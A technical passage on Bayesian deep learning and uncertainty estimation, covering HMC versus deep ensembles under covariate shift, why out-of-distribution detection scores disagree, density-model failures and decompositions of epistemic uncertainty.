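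HMC needs this much computation because it calculates the gradient from every training image at every step, and a single draw from the posterior can take thousands of steps. Stochastic-gradient samplers, such as SGLD (stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics), estimate the gradient from a small batch of images and add random noise. They need far less computation but don't sample the posterior exactly.

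An earlier sampling study, *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020), found that the posterior gave systematically worse predictions than simpler methods. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues blame this largely on data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. The copies aren't independent observations, so they don't fit easily into Bayes's rule. Without augmentation, HMC was more accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images than a deep ensemble, and over 5 percentage points more accurate than a single trained network.

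### How closely the approximations matched HMC

The study compared methods by agreement and total variation. Agreement is the share of test images on which two methods choose the same class. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, averaged over the images. If HMC assigns a photograph probabilities of 60% for cat and 40% for dog, and another method assigns 80% and 20%, the two agree on the class but have a total variation of 0.2 on that photograph.

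Separate HMC runs also differ a little, so the researchers compared one run with two others to get a baseline. None of the approximations matched HMC as closely as that. Deep ensembles came about as close as SGLD, and both came closer than mean-field VI, even though mean-field VI is explicitly an approximation to the posterior and ordinary ensemble training is not. (The paper's text puts ensembles ahead of the stochastic-gradient samplers on total variation for CIFAR-10, but its table of results puts them behind.)

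HMC also detected OOD images better than deep ensembles did, both when those images were CIFAR-100 photographs and when they were SVHN house numbers. ODIN, a method designed for OOD detection, performed about as well as HMC on CIFAR-100 and clearly better on SVHN.

On corrupted images, the ranking reversed. At the strongest level of pixelation, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues measured 44% accuracy for HMC and 69% for a single trained network. Deep ensembles and mean-field VI also held up well. Since HMC approximates the posterior most closely of these methods, the results suggest that closeness to the posterior is not what makes a method robust to corruption.

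In the post *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*, Lucius Bushnaq argues that the sampler didn't cover the posterior properly, and notes that the HMC networks generalized worse than ordinary ones. HMC did do worse on corrupted images, but it did better on ordinary test images. His doubt about coverage is harder to dismiss, because several runs can agree with one another and still all miss the same region. But a missed region matters only if it contains different functions, and many don't. For instance, swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the function. The results on corrupted images also have an explanation that doesn't depend on the sampler.

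### A pixel that is always black

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, developed this explanation using two smaller networks, a fully connected one with two hidden layers of 256 units and a small convolutional one. Each HMC run took between 1.5 and 3 hours on eight GPUs or an eight-core TPU and produced 100 draws, of which they discarded the first ten. They compared HMC with a single network and with an ensemble of ten. The single network and the ensemble both used maximum a posteriori (MAP) training, which looks for the weights with the highest posterior density. With a Gaussian prior, this is ordinary training with a penalty on large weights.

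In every MNIST training image the corner pixels are black, with a value of 0. Let w be the weight from one of these "dead pixels" to a hidden unit, and W all the other weights. The unit receives w × 0 = 0 from the pixel whatever w is, so w has no effect on any training prediction, and the likelihood depends only on W. If the prior treats w as independent of the other weights, as it usually does, Bayes's rule gives

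p(w, W | D) ∝ p(D | W) p(W) p(w).

The factor p(w) comes through unchanged. After 60,000 digits, the posterior of w is still exactly its prior.

Noise at test time can change the values of the dead pixels. The study used a Gaussian prior with a variance of 0.01 and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3. Across draws from the posterior, each dead pixel therefore adds a variance of about 0.01 × 9 = 0.09 to the input of a hidden unit. A hundred dead pixels add a variance of about 9, or a standard deviation of about 3.

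Averaging over many draws doesn't remove this disturbance, because ReLU units cut off negative inputs. In a linear model, positive and negative weights would cancel, so the disturbance would raise the variance of the prediction but leave its mean unchanged. Suppose instead that a ReLU unit's input on the clean image is −1, so that its output is 0. With random disturbances of standard deviation 3, its average output becomes about 0.76, and later layers receive activity from a unit that should have been off.

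MAP training avoids the problem. The prior's penalty, −w²/(2 × 0.01), is the only term in the log posterior that contains w, and its maximum is at w = 0, so the trained network multiplies the noise by zero. Without the penalty, w would stay at its random starting value because its gradient is zero on every training image. How those networks treat dead pixels therefore depends on the initialization. Standard starting values are small, so networks trained without a penalty were still fairly robust, but larger starting values made accuracy worse on most corruptions.

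This answers Bushnaq's objection for these weights, because the result is a property of the exact posterior. HMC also samples them easily. When only a Gaussian prior acts on a weight, it swings back and forth like a pendulum along HMC's simulated trajectory. The study's trajectories last a quarter of one back-and-forth swing, which is long enough to replace the weight's old value with an independent one.

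### Pixels that vary together

Dead pixels would be easy to delete, but the argument also covers any linear dependence among the inputs. Take two neighbouring pixels that have equal values in every training image. Their joint contribution to a hidden unit is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = ½(w₁ + w₂)(x₁ + x₂) + ½(w₁ − w₂)(x₁ − x₂).

In training, x₁ − x₂ is always zero, so the data can determine only the sum of the two weights. Under independent Gaussian priors with equal variance, the difference w₁ − w₂ is independent of the sum and keeps its prior distribution. MAP training sets this difference to zero. If noise later makes the pixels unequal, HMC's prediction changes with x₁ − x₂ but the MAP network's doesn't. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues prove the same for any fixed weighted sum of the inputs that is constant across the training set.

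They checked this by splitting the first-layer weights along the principal components of MNIST, which are directions in pixel space ordered by how much the training images vary along them. In directions with almost no variation, the HMC draws followed the prior almost exactly, while the MAP weights were close to zero. Noise along the 50 directions with the least variation hurt HMC but hardly affected the MAP network. The two were about equally robust to noise along the 50 directions with the most variation.

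A convolutional network applies the same small filter across the image, so none of its first-layer weights is tied to a particular corner pixel. The relevant dependence is among the pixels in each patch the filter covers, here 5 by 5 pixels. Moving a digit sideways produces patches like those in training, so it should do little harm, while noise breaks the dependence among neighbouring pixels. This fits the results, in which HMC was most competitive on shifts, rotations and changes of scale and did badly on noise.

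The convolutional network also did badly when the whole image became brighter. If every pixel rises by c, a filter's output changes by c times the sum of its weights, and if that change is negative enough, the ReLU units output zero everywhere. With a Laplace prior, which allows more large weights than a Gaussian, HMC did no better than guessing on brightened or fogged digits, while the deep ensemble's accuracy stayed above 90%.

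### Why a cruder approximation can be more robust

The table gives the accuracy of the fully connected network on MNIST.

| Test images | MAP | Mean-field VI | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary digits | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Changed scale | 77.6% | 70.5% | 69.5% |
| Brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Stripe | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |
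| Outlines only | 68.0% | 70.0% | 63.3% |

The three methods are within 0.6 points of one another on ordinary digits, so a normal test set would not reveal the 27-point gap under noise.

Mean-field VI does better than HMC under noise because it treats weights as independent, the same defect that made it overconfident between clusters in the experiments of Foong and colleagues. In the two-pixel example, it can fix w₁ + w₂ only by fixing both weights. This also fixes their difference, which protects the prediction under noise. The defect doesn't help with dead pixels, because their weights are already independent of the rest. That may be why mean-field VI still does worse than the MAP network under noise. This doesn't explain why mean-field VI beats the MAP network by 18 points on brightness.

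Longer sampling didn't close the gap. When Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues increased the number of draws from 100 to 1,200, HMC's accuracy went from 22.3% to 23.4% on brightened digits and from 90.7% to 91.3% on impulse noise. Sharpening the posterior to favour the best-fitting weights didn't close the gap either; it helped on some kinds of noise but hurt on brightness and stripes.

Very small training sets leave more directions undetermined. With 50 training digits, HMC classified 53.4% of ordinary test digits correctly and MAP training 66.4%, while with 1,000 digits both reached about 90%. Bayesian methods may still be useful for detection when data are scarce, because a model that classifies digits poorly can still be good at recognizing unusual images. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, trained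 on at most 5,000 images from MNIST or CIFAR-10 and found that Bayesian OOD scores beat the corresponding scores from non-Bayesian networks.

HMC's behaviour under noise is less clearly a failure of uncertainty. A hospital that wants to catch damaged scans might welcome a model that becomes unsure when the border of the image becomes bright. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues reply that a good representation of uncertainty shouldn't be "I have little idea" when a person can still easily recognize the image. They also measured calibration and log-likelihood, the log of the probability given to the true class. On average, HMC did better than a single MAP network on both measures, but it did much worse than deep ensembles under heavy corruption.

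### A prior from the covariance of the data

The independent Gaussian prior contains an assumption that hardly anyone would state on purpose, namely that a corner pixel matters as much to a digit's identity as a central one. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues replace it in the first layer with a prior they call EmpCov:

w ~ N(0, αΣ + εI),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, α sets the scale and ε is a small positive number. For convolutional networks, Σ is the covariance of the patches. If two pixels each have variance 1 and are always equal, the prior variance is 2α + ε in the direction they share and only ε in the direction of their difference. Weights that the data can't determine therefore start near zero and stay there. The prior uses the training images but not their labels.

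With the convolutional network on MNIST, EmpCov raised HMC's accuracy from 32.7% to 58.3% under Gaussian noise and from 90.7% to 96.5% under impulse noise. It barely helped with brightness or fog and slightly reduced accuracy on stripes. So the researchers designed another prior that keeps the sum of each filter's weights small, which improved results on brightness and fog. EmpCov helped more broadly for the fully connected network on MNIST and the convolutional network on CIFAR-10, where HMC became competitive with deep ensembles. Even there, HMC did worse than the single MAP network on images with altered contrast. Heavy-tailed priors, which were not based on the data's covariance, did not solve the problem.

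EmpCov assumes that directions with little variation in training don't matter. In another test, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues altered the training images so that ten pixels revealed the correct class, then removed that clue at test time. The altered pixels varied a great deal in training, so EmpCov gave them large weights. The convolutional network's accuracy was about 64% with either EmpCov or the Gaussian prior, while the fully connected network's fell from 90.8% with the Gaussian prior to 87.0% with EmpCov. The researchers also describe a hypothetical dataset of digits written on different wallpapers, where most of the variation would come from the wallpaper.

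The prior that makes predictions robust to bright pixels in a corner may also make strange inputs harder to detect. A first layer that nearly ignores the border can't contribute much uncertainty when something odd appears there.

### What a deep ensemble approximates

Deep ensembles came fairly close to HMC on ordinary images and did much better than HMC on corrupted ones. These results bear on a dispute about what ensembles compute. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argue that ensembles are an effective way to approximate the Bayesian average. A neural network's posterior has many separate peaks, and members trained from different random starts can reach different ones, whereas a single Gaussian approximation usually covers one. Averaging the members' predictions therefore roughly approximates the integral over weights.

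According to *Bayesian Deep Learning for Discrete Choice* (2025), the approximation is good only if training finds the posterior's various peaks and these are sharp and equally high. If two narrow peaks hold 90% and 10% of the posterior probability, an ensemble whose members divide evenly between them counts them equally. Two members can also land on the same peak, and an ensemble leaves out all the nearby weight settings that fit almost as well.

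Adding more members doesn't fix this, since they all sit at peaks of the posterior. D'Angelo and Fortuin, in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (2021), add a training term that pushes members apart, so that a large ensemble can approach the posterior. But according to *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of ensembles for forecasting El Niño, even ensembles with guarantees of this kind don't beat ordinary ones. If ensembles helped because they represent the posterior, those that represent it more faithfully should do better.

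The same study gives a reason ensembles help that doesn't depend on approximating a posterior. The usual losses are convex, so the loss of the averaged prediction is never higher than the average loss of the members. Suppose two networks assign the true class probabilities of 90% and 30%. Their log losses are 0.11 and 1.20, which average 0.65, while the averaged prediction of 60% has a loss of 0.51. This holds for any set of models and any input, familiar or not. However, it guarantees only that the ensemble does no worse than its members do on average, not that the members will disagree where they should.

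Abe and colleagues argue in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) that a single larger network can reproduce the benefits of an ensemble, including those on OOD data. They argue that an ensemble's performance on shifted data follows largely from its accuracy on familiar data, and that the diversity of its members adds little beyond that. This would undercut the idea that disagreement between members provides special information about unfamiliar inputs.

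Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, defend the Bayesian reading differently, by showing that an ensemble is an exact Bayesian average under a prior that is learned from the data and puts all its probability on a finite set of points. This supports the Bayesian reading less than the title suggests, because one could construct such a prior after training for almost any average of a few models. The label "Bayesian" alone therefore doesn't determine how the ensemble should behave on a letter B. The result does show how strong an assumption this prior is, since it rules out every function except the ones that training found.

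In the HMC studies, ensembles resemble the posterior on familiar images, as Wilson and Izmailov would expect. But the posterior isn't robust to noise, so the ensembles' robustness can't come from this resemblance. It comes from MAP training, which sets the undetermined weights to zero in every member. All ten members therefore make the same assumption about dead pixels, and their disagreement doesn't reflect any uncertainty about it.

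### Later sampling studies

More recent work has mainly tried to reduce the computation that sampling requires. Thiagarajan, Zaki and Shields (2025), in *Accelerating Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks and Neural Operators*, first train the whole network with VI to find which weights contribute to predictive uncertainty. Because many contribute little, they can speed up full-batch HMC for networks with tens to hundreds of thousands of parameters. These networks are no larger than the fully connected network of 2021, which had about 269,000 parameters. The shortcut could also hide the dead-pixel problem. If the analysis uses inputs like the training data, the weights of dead pixels will look unimportant, although they matter a great deal when the border pixels light up.

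*MPL-HMC* (2026) describes a modified sampler and tests it on an MNIST network with 21,210 parameters. The network takes 100 principal components as input instead of pixels. This preprocessing removes the directions with the least variation, so noise in those directions never reaches the network. A robustness test of this network would therefore measure the effects of both the preprocessing and the posterior.

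Stochastic-gradient samplers tend to produce draws that are too similar. To address this, Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Expanded Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, write each weight matrix as a product of several matrices, which changes the path the sampler takes. They report better results on image classification and OOD robustness, and include a comparison with HMC. None of these three studies directly repeats the 2021 experiments on corrupted images, so the evidence for HMC's weakness there still rests mainly on one group's work. The size of the effect in larger networks still needs replication, although the proof about dead pixels does not.

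### How much disagreement would survive perfect inference

With perfect inference, HMC, SGLD and VI would not differ if they shared a prior, an architecture and a likelihood. On the fully connected network under Gaussian noise, HMC and mean-field VI differed by 19 points of accuracy. Changing the first-layer prior while keeping HMC changed the convolutional network's accuracy by 26 points under the same kind of noise. These figures come from different networks and measure accuracy rather than uncertainty, so they can't be used to calculate how much of the disagreement is due to the prior and how much to the approximation. They suggest, however, that the prior can matter as much as the approximation on realistic images.

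Performance on ordinary test data would rarely help in choosing a prior. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues found that HMC's performance on familiar data changed little with the scale of the prior and was similar for several standard priors. More training images of the same kind wouldn't help either. If the corner pixel is black in every image, two people who start with different priors on its weight will disagree just as much after exact inference on 60 million digits.

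## Counterexamples showing that scores measure different things

Two uncertainty scores can rank the same inputs in opposite orders even when both are computed from the same prior, network and exact posterior. Small constructed examples show this most clearly because readers can check the numbers by hand.

### Five common scores

Let p_c be the probability of class c averaged over M networks or posterior draws, and let p⁽ᵐ⁾ be the list of class probabilities from network or draw m alone. In each row, a higher value means more uncertainty.

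| Score | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum class probability | 1 − max p_c | The model's own estimate of the chance that its top class is wrong |
| Predictive entropy | H(p) = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c | How evenly the average prediction spreads over the known classes |
| Mutual information | H(p) − (1/M) Σ H(p⁽ᵐ⁾) | How much the networks disagree |
| Feature distance | min over c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c) | Distance to the nearest class centre in feature space |
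| Input density | −log p(x) | How thinly the training distribution covers the region around x |

In the distance formula, h(x) contains the activations of the network's last hidden layer, μ_c is their average over the training images of class c, and Σ is their covariance around those averages. The formula gives the squared Mahalanobis distance, which weights differences more heavily in directions where the training activations vary little. The density p(x) usually comes from a separate model trained on the inputs without labels.

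The maximum class probability, entropy and mutual information are computed only from the networks' class probabilities. Two images that look nothing alike therefore get the same values if each network gives the same probabilities for both.

### Two networks and two classes

Suppose that two networks both return (0.5, 0.5) on input A, but on input B one returns (1, 0) and the other returns (0, 1). The average prediction is (0.5, 0.5) on both inputs, and its entropy is 1 bit, but the mutual information is 0 on A and 1 bit on B.

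Someone who needs to know how often the prediction will be wrong should treat A and B alike. But someone choosing which input to label next should prefer B, because a label there would show which network is wrong, whereas on A all the networks assign each outcome a 50% probability.

Suppose the networks return (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) on a third input, C. The average is (0.7, 0.3), with an entropy of 0.88 bits, and the mutual information is 0.15 bits. A is therefore more uncertain than C by entropy but less uncertain by mutual information.

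With two classes, maximum class probability and entropy always rank predictions by uncertainty in the same order, but with three they can conflict. The prediction (0.5, 0.5, 0) is more uncertain than (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) by maximum probability, 0.5 against 0.6, but less uncertain by entropy, 1 bit against 1.37.

### Confidence against distance

In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) built two datasets in the plane on which classifier confidence and distance give opposite results. Confidence was the maximum class probability from a linear classifier, and distance was measured from each test point to the nearest training point. Both methods classified every familiar test point correctly.

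In one dataset, the two classes form tight clusters around (−10, −10) and (−2, −2), and the OOD points lie around (6.5, 6.5). The classifier's boundary runs roughly halfway between the classes, about 5.7 from each centre and 17.7 from the centre of the OOD points. A linear classifier's confidence rises with distance from its boundary, so it was more confident on every OOD point than on any familiar one. Its AUROC was 0%, and that of the distance score was 100%. (Reversing the confidence score would have given perfect detection, but a user without OOD examples couldn't know that.)

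In the other dataset, one class has nine points on a circle around (−5, −5) and six outliers near (−0.8, −0.8), and the second class has fifteen points on a circle around (8, 8). The OOD points lie around the origin, closer to the boundary than the familiar points, so detecting them by confidence scored 100%. Detecting them by distance scored only 32.5%. The centre of the OOD points is about 1.1 from the centre of the outliers, while neighbouring points are 1.7 apart on the first circle and 1.04 apart on the second. Half of the familiar points were held out for testing, and many of these were farther from the nearest training point than the OOD points were.

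The result also depends on how one combines the distances. When Tajwar and colleagues averaged the squared distances to all training points of a class and took the nearest class, the AUROC on this dataset rose from 32.5% to 100%, because averaging diluted the effect of the outliers. When they averaged over the classes as well, it fell to 0%, because the OOD points lie between the two classes and so have a low average distance to both.

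### Sixteen pairs of real datasets

They then trained 34-layer networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or SVHN and tested them on images from other datasets, which gave 16 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar data. They compared the maximum class probability with ODIN, Mahalanobis distance and their own method. ODIN divides the logits by a temperature before computing the maximum, and can also shift each pixel slightly to raise that maximum. Their own method averages the squared feature distances from the input to 20 stored images of each class, and uses the average for the nearest class.

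No method beat another on all 16 pairs. With the full training sets and no OOD images for tuning, Mahalanobis distance beat ODIN on 12 pairs. With 10% of the training data, it beat ODIN on only 3. The table gives AUROC for some of the networks trained on CIFAR-100.

| Unfamiliar images | Training data | Maximum probability | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 100% | 80.7% | 81.2% | 88.1% |
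| House numbers (SVHN) | 10% | 55.8% | 52.8% | 82.3% |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 100% | 82.7% | 84.7% | 86.9% |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 10% | 66.1% | 68.4% | 50.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 78.1% | 78.5% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 61.0% | 62.0% | 55.3% |

Tajwar and colleagues say Mahalanobis distance performed worse because a covariance matrix is hard to estimate from little data. That can't be the whole explanation, because the method still worked well on house numbers with the same matrix.

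Counting wins also exaggerates the reversal. ODIN overtook Mahalanobis distance on ten pairs when the data shrank, but five of those involved networks trained on SVHN, where the two methods never differed by more than 1.2 points. The larger gaps in the table are stronger evidence of a reversal.

Tuning the methods' settings on OOD images didn't produce a consistent winner either, although it sometimes helped a lot. For a network trained on a tenth of CIFAR-10, tuning raised ODIN's AUROC on images of house numbers from 55.5% to 93.5%. Tajwar and colleagues conclude that OOD detection is too broad a problem and that researchers should look for narrower settings in which methods perform consistently. Later benchmarks have tested many more methods and datasets.

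### Why unfamiliar images can have a higher density

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested input density, which looks like the most direct way to detect OOD inputs. They used a flow, an invertible network that maps images to a simple distribution and so gives an exact density. They measured density in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density, divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower number means a higher density.

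A flow trained on CIFAR-10 gave house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 test images. House numbers averaged 2.39 bits per value and the test images 3.46, where fewer bits means higher density. Each image has 3,072 values, so the total difference is about 3,300 bits, which makes the density of a typical house number about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. Similarly, a flow trained on photographs of clothing gave clothing 2.96 bits per value and handwritten digits 1.83. Two other kinds of density model behaved the same way, and averaging five flows didn't help. However, a flow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher density than house numbers.

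Nalisnick and colleagues explain the result by comparing the means and variances of the datasets. Images of house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less around them. For a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, the log density at x is a constant minus half the squared length of x. Data with mean zero and variance v per dimension therefore have an average log density of that constant minus vd/2. If familiar data have v = 1 and unfamiliar data have v = 0.8, the unfamiliar data score higher by 0.1d. With 3,072 dimensions, the difference is 307 in the natural logarithm, even though the density model is perfect.

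As predicted, reducing the contrast of images raised their density. But the derivation behind this prediction is only approximate and covers a restricted type of flow. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found a related pattern in which simple images always got the highest densities and complex ones tended to get the lowest. A score that corrected for complexity detected OOD images about as well as the best methods of the time, or better.

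Such images can be rare despite their high density. Almost all draws from the 3,072-dimensional Gaussian have a length close to √3,072, or about 55, so they practically never land near zero, where the density is highest. A typicality test therefore flags inputs whose density is either unusually high or unusually low.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this test also requires choosing which property of a point to check. One could check the average of the point's coordinates, which should be close to zero, instead of its length. The origin has an atypical length but a typical average, while the point whose coordinates all equal 1 has a typical length but an average about 55 standard deviations from zero.

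A better density model doesn't necessarily detect OOD inputs better either. Li and colleagues consider familiar data from a Gaussian with mean 0 and OOD data from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The correct density of the familiar data ranks points by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A badly wrong model, a Gaussian centred far to the left, ranks larger values as less likely and gets 92.1%, the best possible here. In their experiments, a diffusion transformer, a newer type of image generator, failed badly at detecting photographs of textures but did fairly well on photographs of plants and animals.

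### Changing the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that density is unsuitable as a score even without estimation error, because it depends on how one describes the input. If z = f(x) is an invertible change of description in one dimension, then

p_Z(z) = p_X(x) / |f′(x)|.

The density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where it squeezes them together. In higher dimensions, the determinant of the matrix of derivatives replaces f′.

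Suppose a factory makes cubes whose side length x varies between 0 and 1 metre, with probability density 2x. A cube with a side of 0.9 has density 1.8, and one with a side of 0.1 has density 0.2. If the factory records the area of a face, x², every cube has density 2x/2x = 1. If it records the volume, x³, the density is 2x/3x² = 2/(3x), which is 0.74 for the large cube and 6.7 for the small one. A detector that flags low densities would flag small cubes if it used side length and large cubes if it used volume, and it could not tell cubes apart if it used area. These results differ even though the cubes, and the probability of producing any given range of them, are the same in all three cases.

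Le Lan and Dinh prove that changing coordinates can make density rank inputs in almost any order. For any positive density and any continuous score that stays above some positive number, some continuous invertible map makes the new density equal to the score at every point. In two or more dimensions, another map can swap the densities of a familiar and an unusual point without changing the overall distribution. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) gives an example where a change of variables makes the background data line up closely with the anomalies, so a search for low densities fails.

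They also construct an image in which almost all the pixels are nearly black, about one in 1,000 is white and one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. A person would pick out the white pixels as anomalies, but these occupy such a small range of colour values that they have the same density as the black ones. Only the dark grey has a low density. Because the dark grey is ten times rarer than white, the example shows a conflict between rarity and visual contrast more than a clear mistake.

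A ratio of densities avoids the dependence on coordinates. Let q(x) be the density of the OOD inputs and π the share of inputs that are OOD. Bayes's rule gives

P(OOD | x) = π q(x) / (π q(x) + (1 − π) p(x)).

A change of coordinates divides the in-distribution density p and the OOD density q by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. If 1% of inputs are OOD and an input is 50 times as dense under q as under p, the probability that it is OOD is about 34%. But calculating this probability requires specifying q, and Le Lan and Dinh note that using p(x) alone amounts to assuming that q is uniform in whatever coordinates the data came in.

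Le Lan and Dinh also discuss a rival explanation, that the failures come from inaccurate models. If house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs never overlap, a perfect model of one should give the other zero density. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even slight random noise would make the distributions overlap. That reply is weak for these two datasets, because if the overlap were tiny, a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would still give house numbers a very low density. Their theorems show that perfect models fail in some coordinates, but not that they fail on these images in pixel coordinates. Inaccurate models may well explain much of what Nalisnick and colleagues observed.

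### Do OOD detectors answer the wrong questions?

Li and colleagues extend this criticism to detectors built on classifiers. A network trained only to tell cats from dogs can do so without learning what distinguishes either from an aeroplane. Its features and probabilities therefore indicate whether an input is unusual or ambiguous for that task, while the user wants to know whether the input came from a different distribution. Li and colleagues call the whole approach misspecified and argue that better scores won't fix it.

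In a small test, a network trained on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks was given images of dogs. The dogs' features largely overlapped with the cats', and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, close to guessing. For larger networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, even a linear classifier trained on the features of both familiar and OOD images couldn't fully separate photographs of new classes from familiar ones. Its error was over 5% with the largest network, which was pretrained on data from across the internet.

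They treat this error as a limit on every feature-based method. That claim is too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might separate the same features better. Another experiment supports their point more directly. Keeping only the feature directions that best separated one OOD dataset from ImageNet improved detection with Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average, but the same directions made detection worse on other OOD datasets. Users therefore can't choose the directions in advance unless they know what the unfamiliar inputs will look like.

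Scores based on class probabilities made some familiar images look OOD and some OOD images look familiar. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects and so have more than one reasonable label. The networks spread probability across several labels for these photographs, and the scores separated them from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 60%. The networks also often gave one class a high probability for images of stripes, which were not in the training data. Across 14 networks and three OOD datasets, a threshold on the maximum class probability that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 66.5% of OOD images on average.

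A model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted at least 95% of examples from SNLI, a dataset based on image captions. SNLI poses the same task in a different style, so the model's confidence was appropriate if its answers were correct.

Li and colleagues also tested the usual remedies:

- Combining feature distance with class probabilities helped on textures but not consistently on other datasets.
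- Training a CIFAR-10 network to be uncertain on sample OOD images improved the detection of most new classes. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered or differently sourced images of the original classes.
- Adding an "other" class worked only for OOD images similar to the samples. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other", recognized bottles and cans as unfamiliar but not hamsters and mice.
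- Larger networks and more varied pretraining improved detection, though slowly for classes that resemble familiar ones.

Their argument about epistemic uncertainty is less convincing. They reason that with unlimited familiar data the posterior collapses onto one model, so epistemic uncertainty vanishes even though OOD inputs still exist. In their experiment, more training data did narrow the posterior and worsen detection. However, only the last layer of that network was uncertain, and familiar images can determine its weights well. No amount of familiar data would determine the weights of dead pixels or make a GP with an RBF kernel certain far from that data. The argument therefore applies to models whose behaviour on familiar inputs fixes their behaviour everywhere, as in the earlier example with only two possible functions.

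A score can also be useful without measuring exactly what the user wants. In the same group's survey of 54 networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy were generally better at detecting OOD inputs by maximum class probability. The experiments show that this relationship is unreliable, particularly for classes close to the training classes, but detectors may still be useful where the OOD inputs are predictable.

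### The parts of epistemic uncertainty

Methods that try to measure epistemic uncertainty may also measure different parts of it. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in the position paper *Why machine learning models fail to fully capture epistemic uncertainty*, split the expected squared error of a regression prediction ŷ at an input x into

σ²(x) + Var(ŷ) + bias².

The noise variance σ²(x) is the aleatoric part. The variance of ŷ describes how much the prediction would change if one collected a new training set and trained again. It has two parts of its own:

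Var(ŷ) = E_D[Var_γ(ŷ | D)] + Var_D(E_γ[ŷ | D]),

where D is the training set and γ stands for the random choices made during training, such as the initial weights. The procedural part, on the left, is the average variance between training runs on the same data. The data part, on the right, is the variance between training sets after averaging over runs. Bias is the difference between the average prediction over all these runs and the true mean outcome. A shift between training and test inputs adds a further source, which they call distributional uncertainty.

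The networks in a deep ensemble are all trained on the same data, so their disagreement measures only the procedural part. It can be zero even when the prediction is badly wrong. Suppose y = x² without noise, the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the model can only fit straight lines. With plenty of data, every least-squares fit is the flat line y = 1/3, whatever the starting weights. The procedural part is zero and the data part is close to zero, but at x = 1 the prediction is off by 2/3. A model that also estimates the noise would give it a variance of about 0.089, although the true variance is zero.

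Jiménez and colleagues found the same confusion in a simulation. The true function oscillates rapidly at small x, where data are scarce, and is smooth at large x, where the noise is stronger. They compared eight methods with a reference that combined 20 training sets, with 10 starting points for each. With 100 training points, the deep ensemble's average epistemic estimate was 0.007 and its average bias was 0.147. With 500 points, these fell to 0.004 and 0.100, but the ensemble's noise estimate still included part of the oscillation.

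This comparison is rough because the paper defines the epistemic estimates as variances but measures bias as an absolute distance. With 100 points, squaring the ensemble's average bias gives about 0.022, which still exceeds its epistemic estimate. HMC and the Laplace approximation don't fit the pattern, since their epistemic estimates were larger than their bias. Those larger estimates don't guarantee accuracy, since with 100 points HMC misjudged the noise by 7.87 on average, compared with 0.24 for the ensemble.

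A Bayesian could object that separating bias from variance assumes one fixed true function. If the true function were drawn at random from a GP's prior, the posterior variance would equal the expected squared error of the GP's prediction, including bias. A model's posterior variance omits bias when its prior excludes or strongly disfavours functions like the true one, as the straight-line model excludes x². In that case, no formula applied to the model's output can recover the missing uncertainty.

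### Which conflicts disappear when the question is fixed

Entropy and mutual information don't contradict each other about the two-network ensemble, because an outcome can be unpredictable even when the networks agree on its probability. Similarly, confidence and distance conflict on Tajwar and colleagues' clusters only if both are supposed to detect unfamiliar inputs. Someone with good reason to extend the straight boundary can be confident about an input's class while also recording that the input is far from the data.

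The same separation resolves part of Steiner's puzzle about the letter B. For any image,

P(8 | image) = P(digit | image) × P(8 | digit, image).

A ten-way classifier estimates only the last factor. A system that reported both factors could give the B a 2% chance of being a digit and, if it is a digit, an 80% chance of being an 8. A single list of ten probabilities has to combine these two estimates.

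Scores can also disagree when they answer the same question, because the answer depends on assumptions about unfamiliar inputs. The three ways of combining distances all measure how far an input is from the training data, yet they gave 32.5%, 100% and 0% on the same points. The linear, RBF and periodic kernels gave different posterior variances for the same function value at x = 31. Two users can both ask for the probability that an input is OOD and get different answers because one expects damaged scans and the other expects new diseases.

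## Benchmarks and direct measurements of agreement

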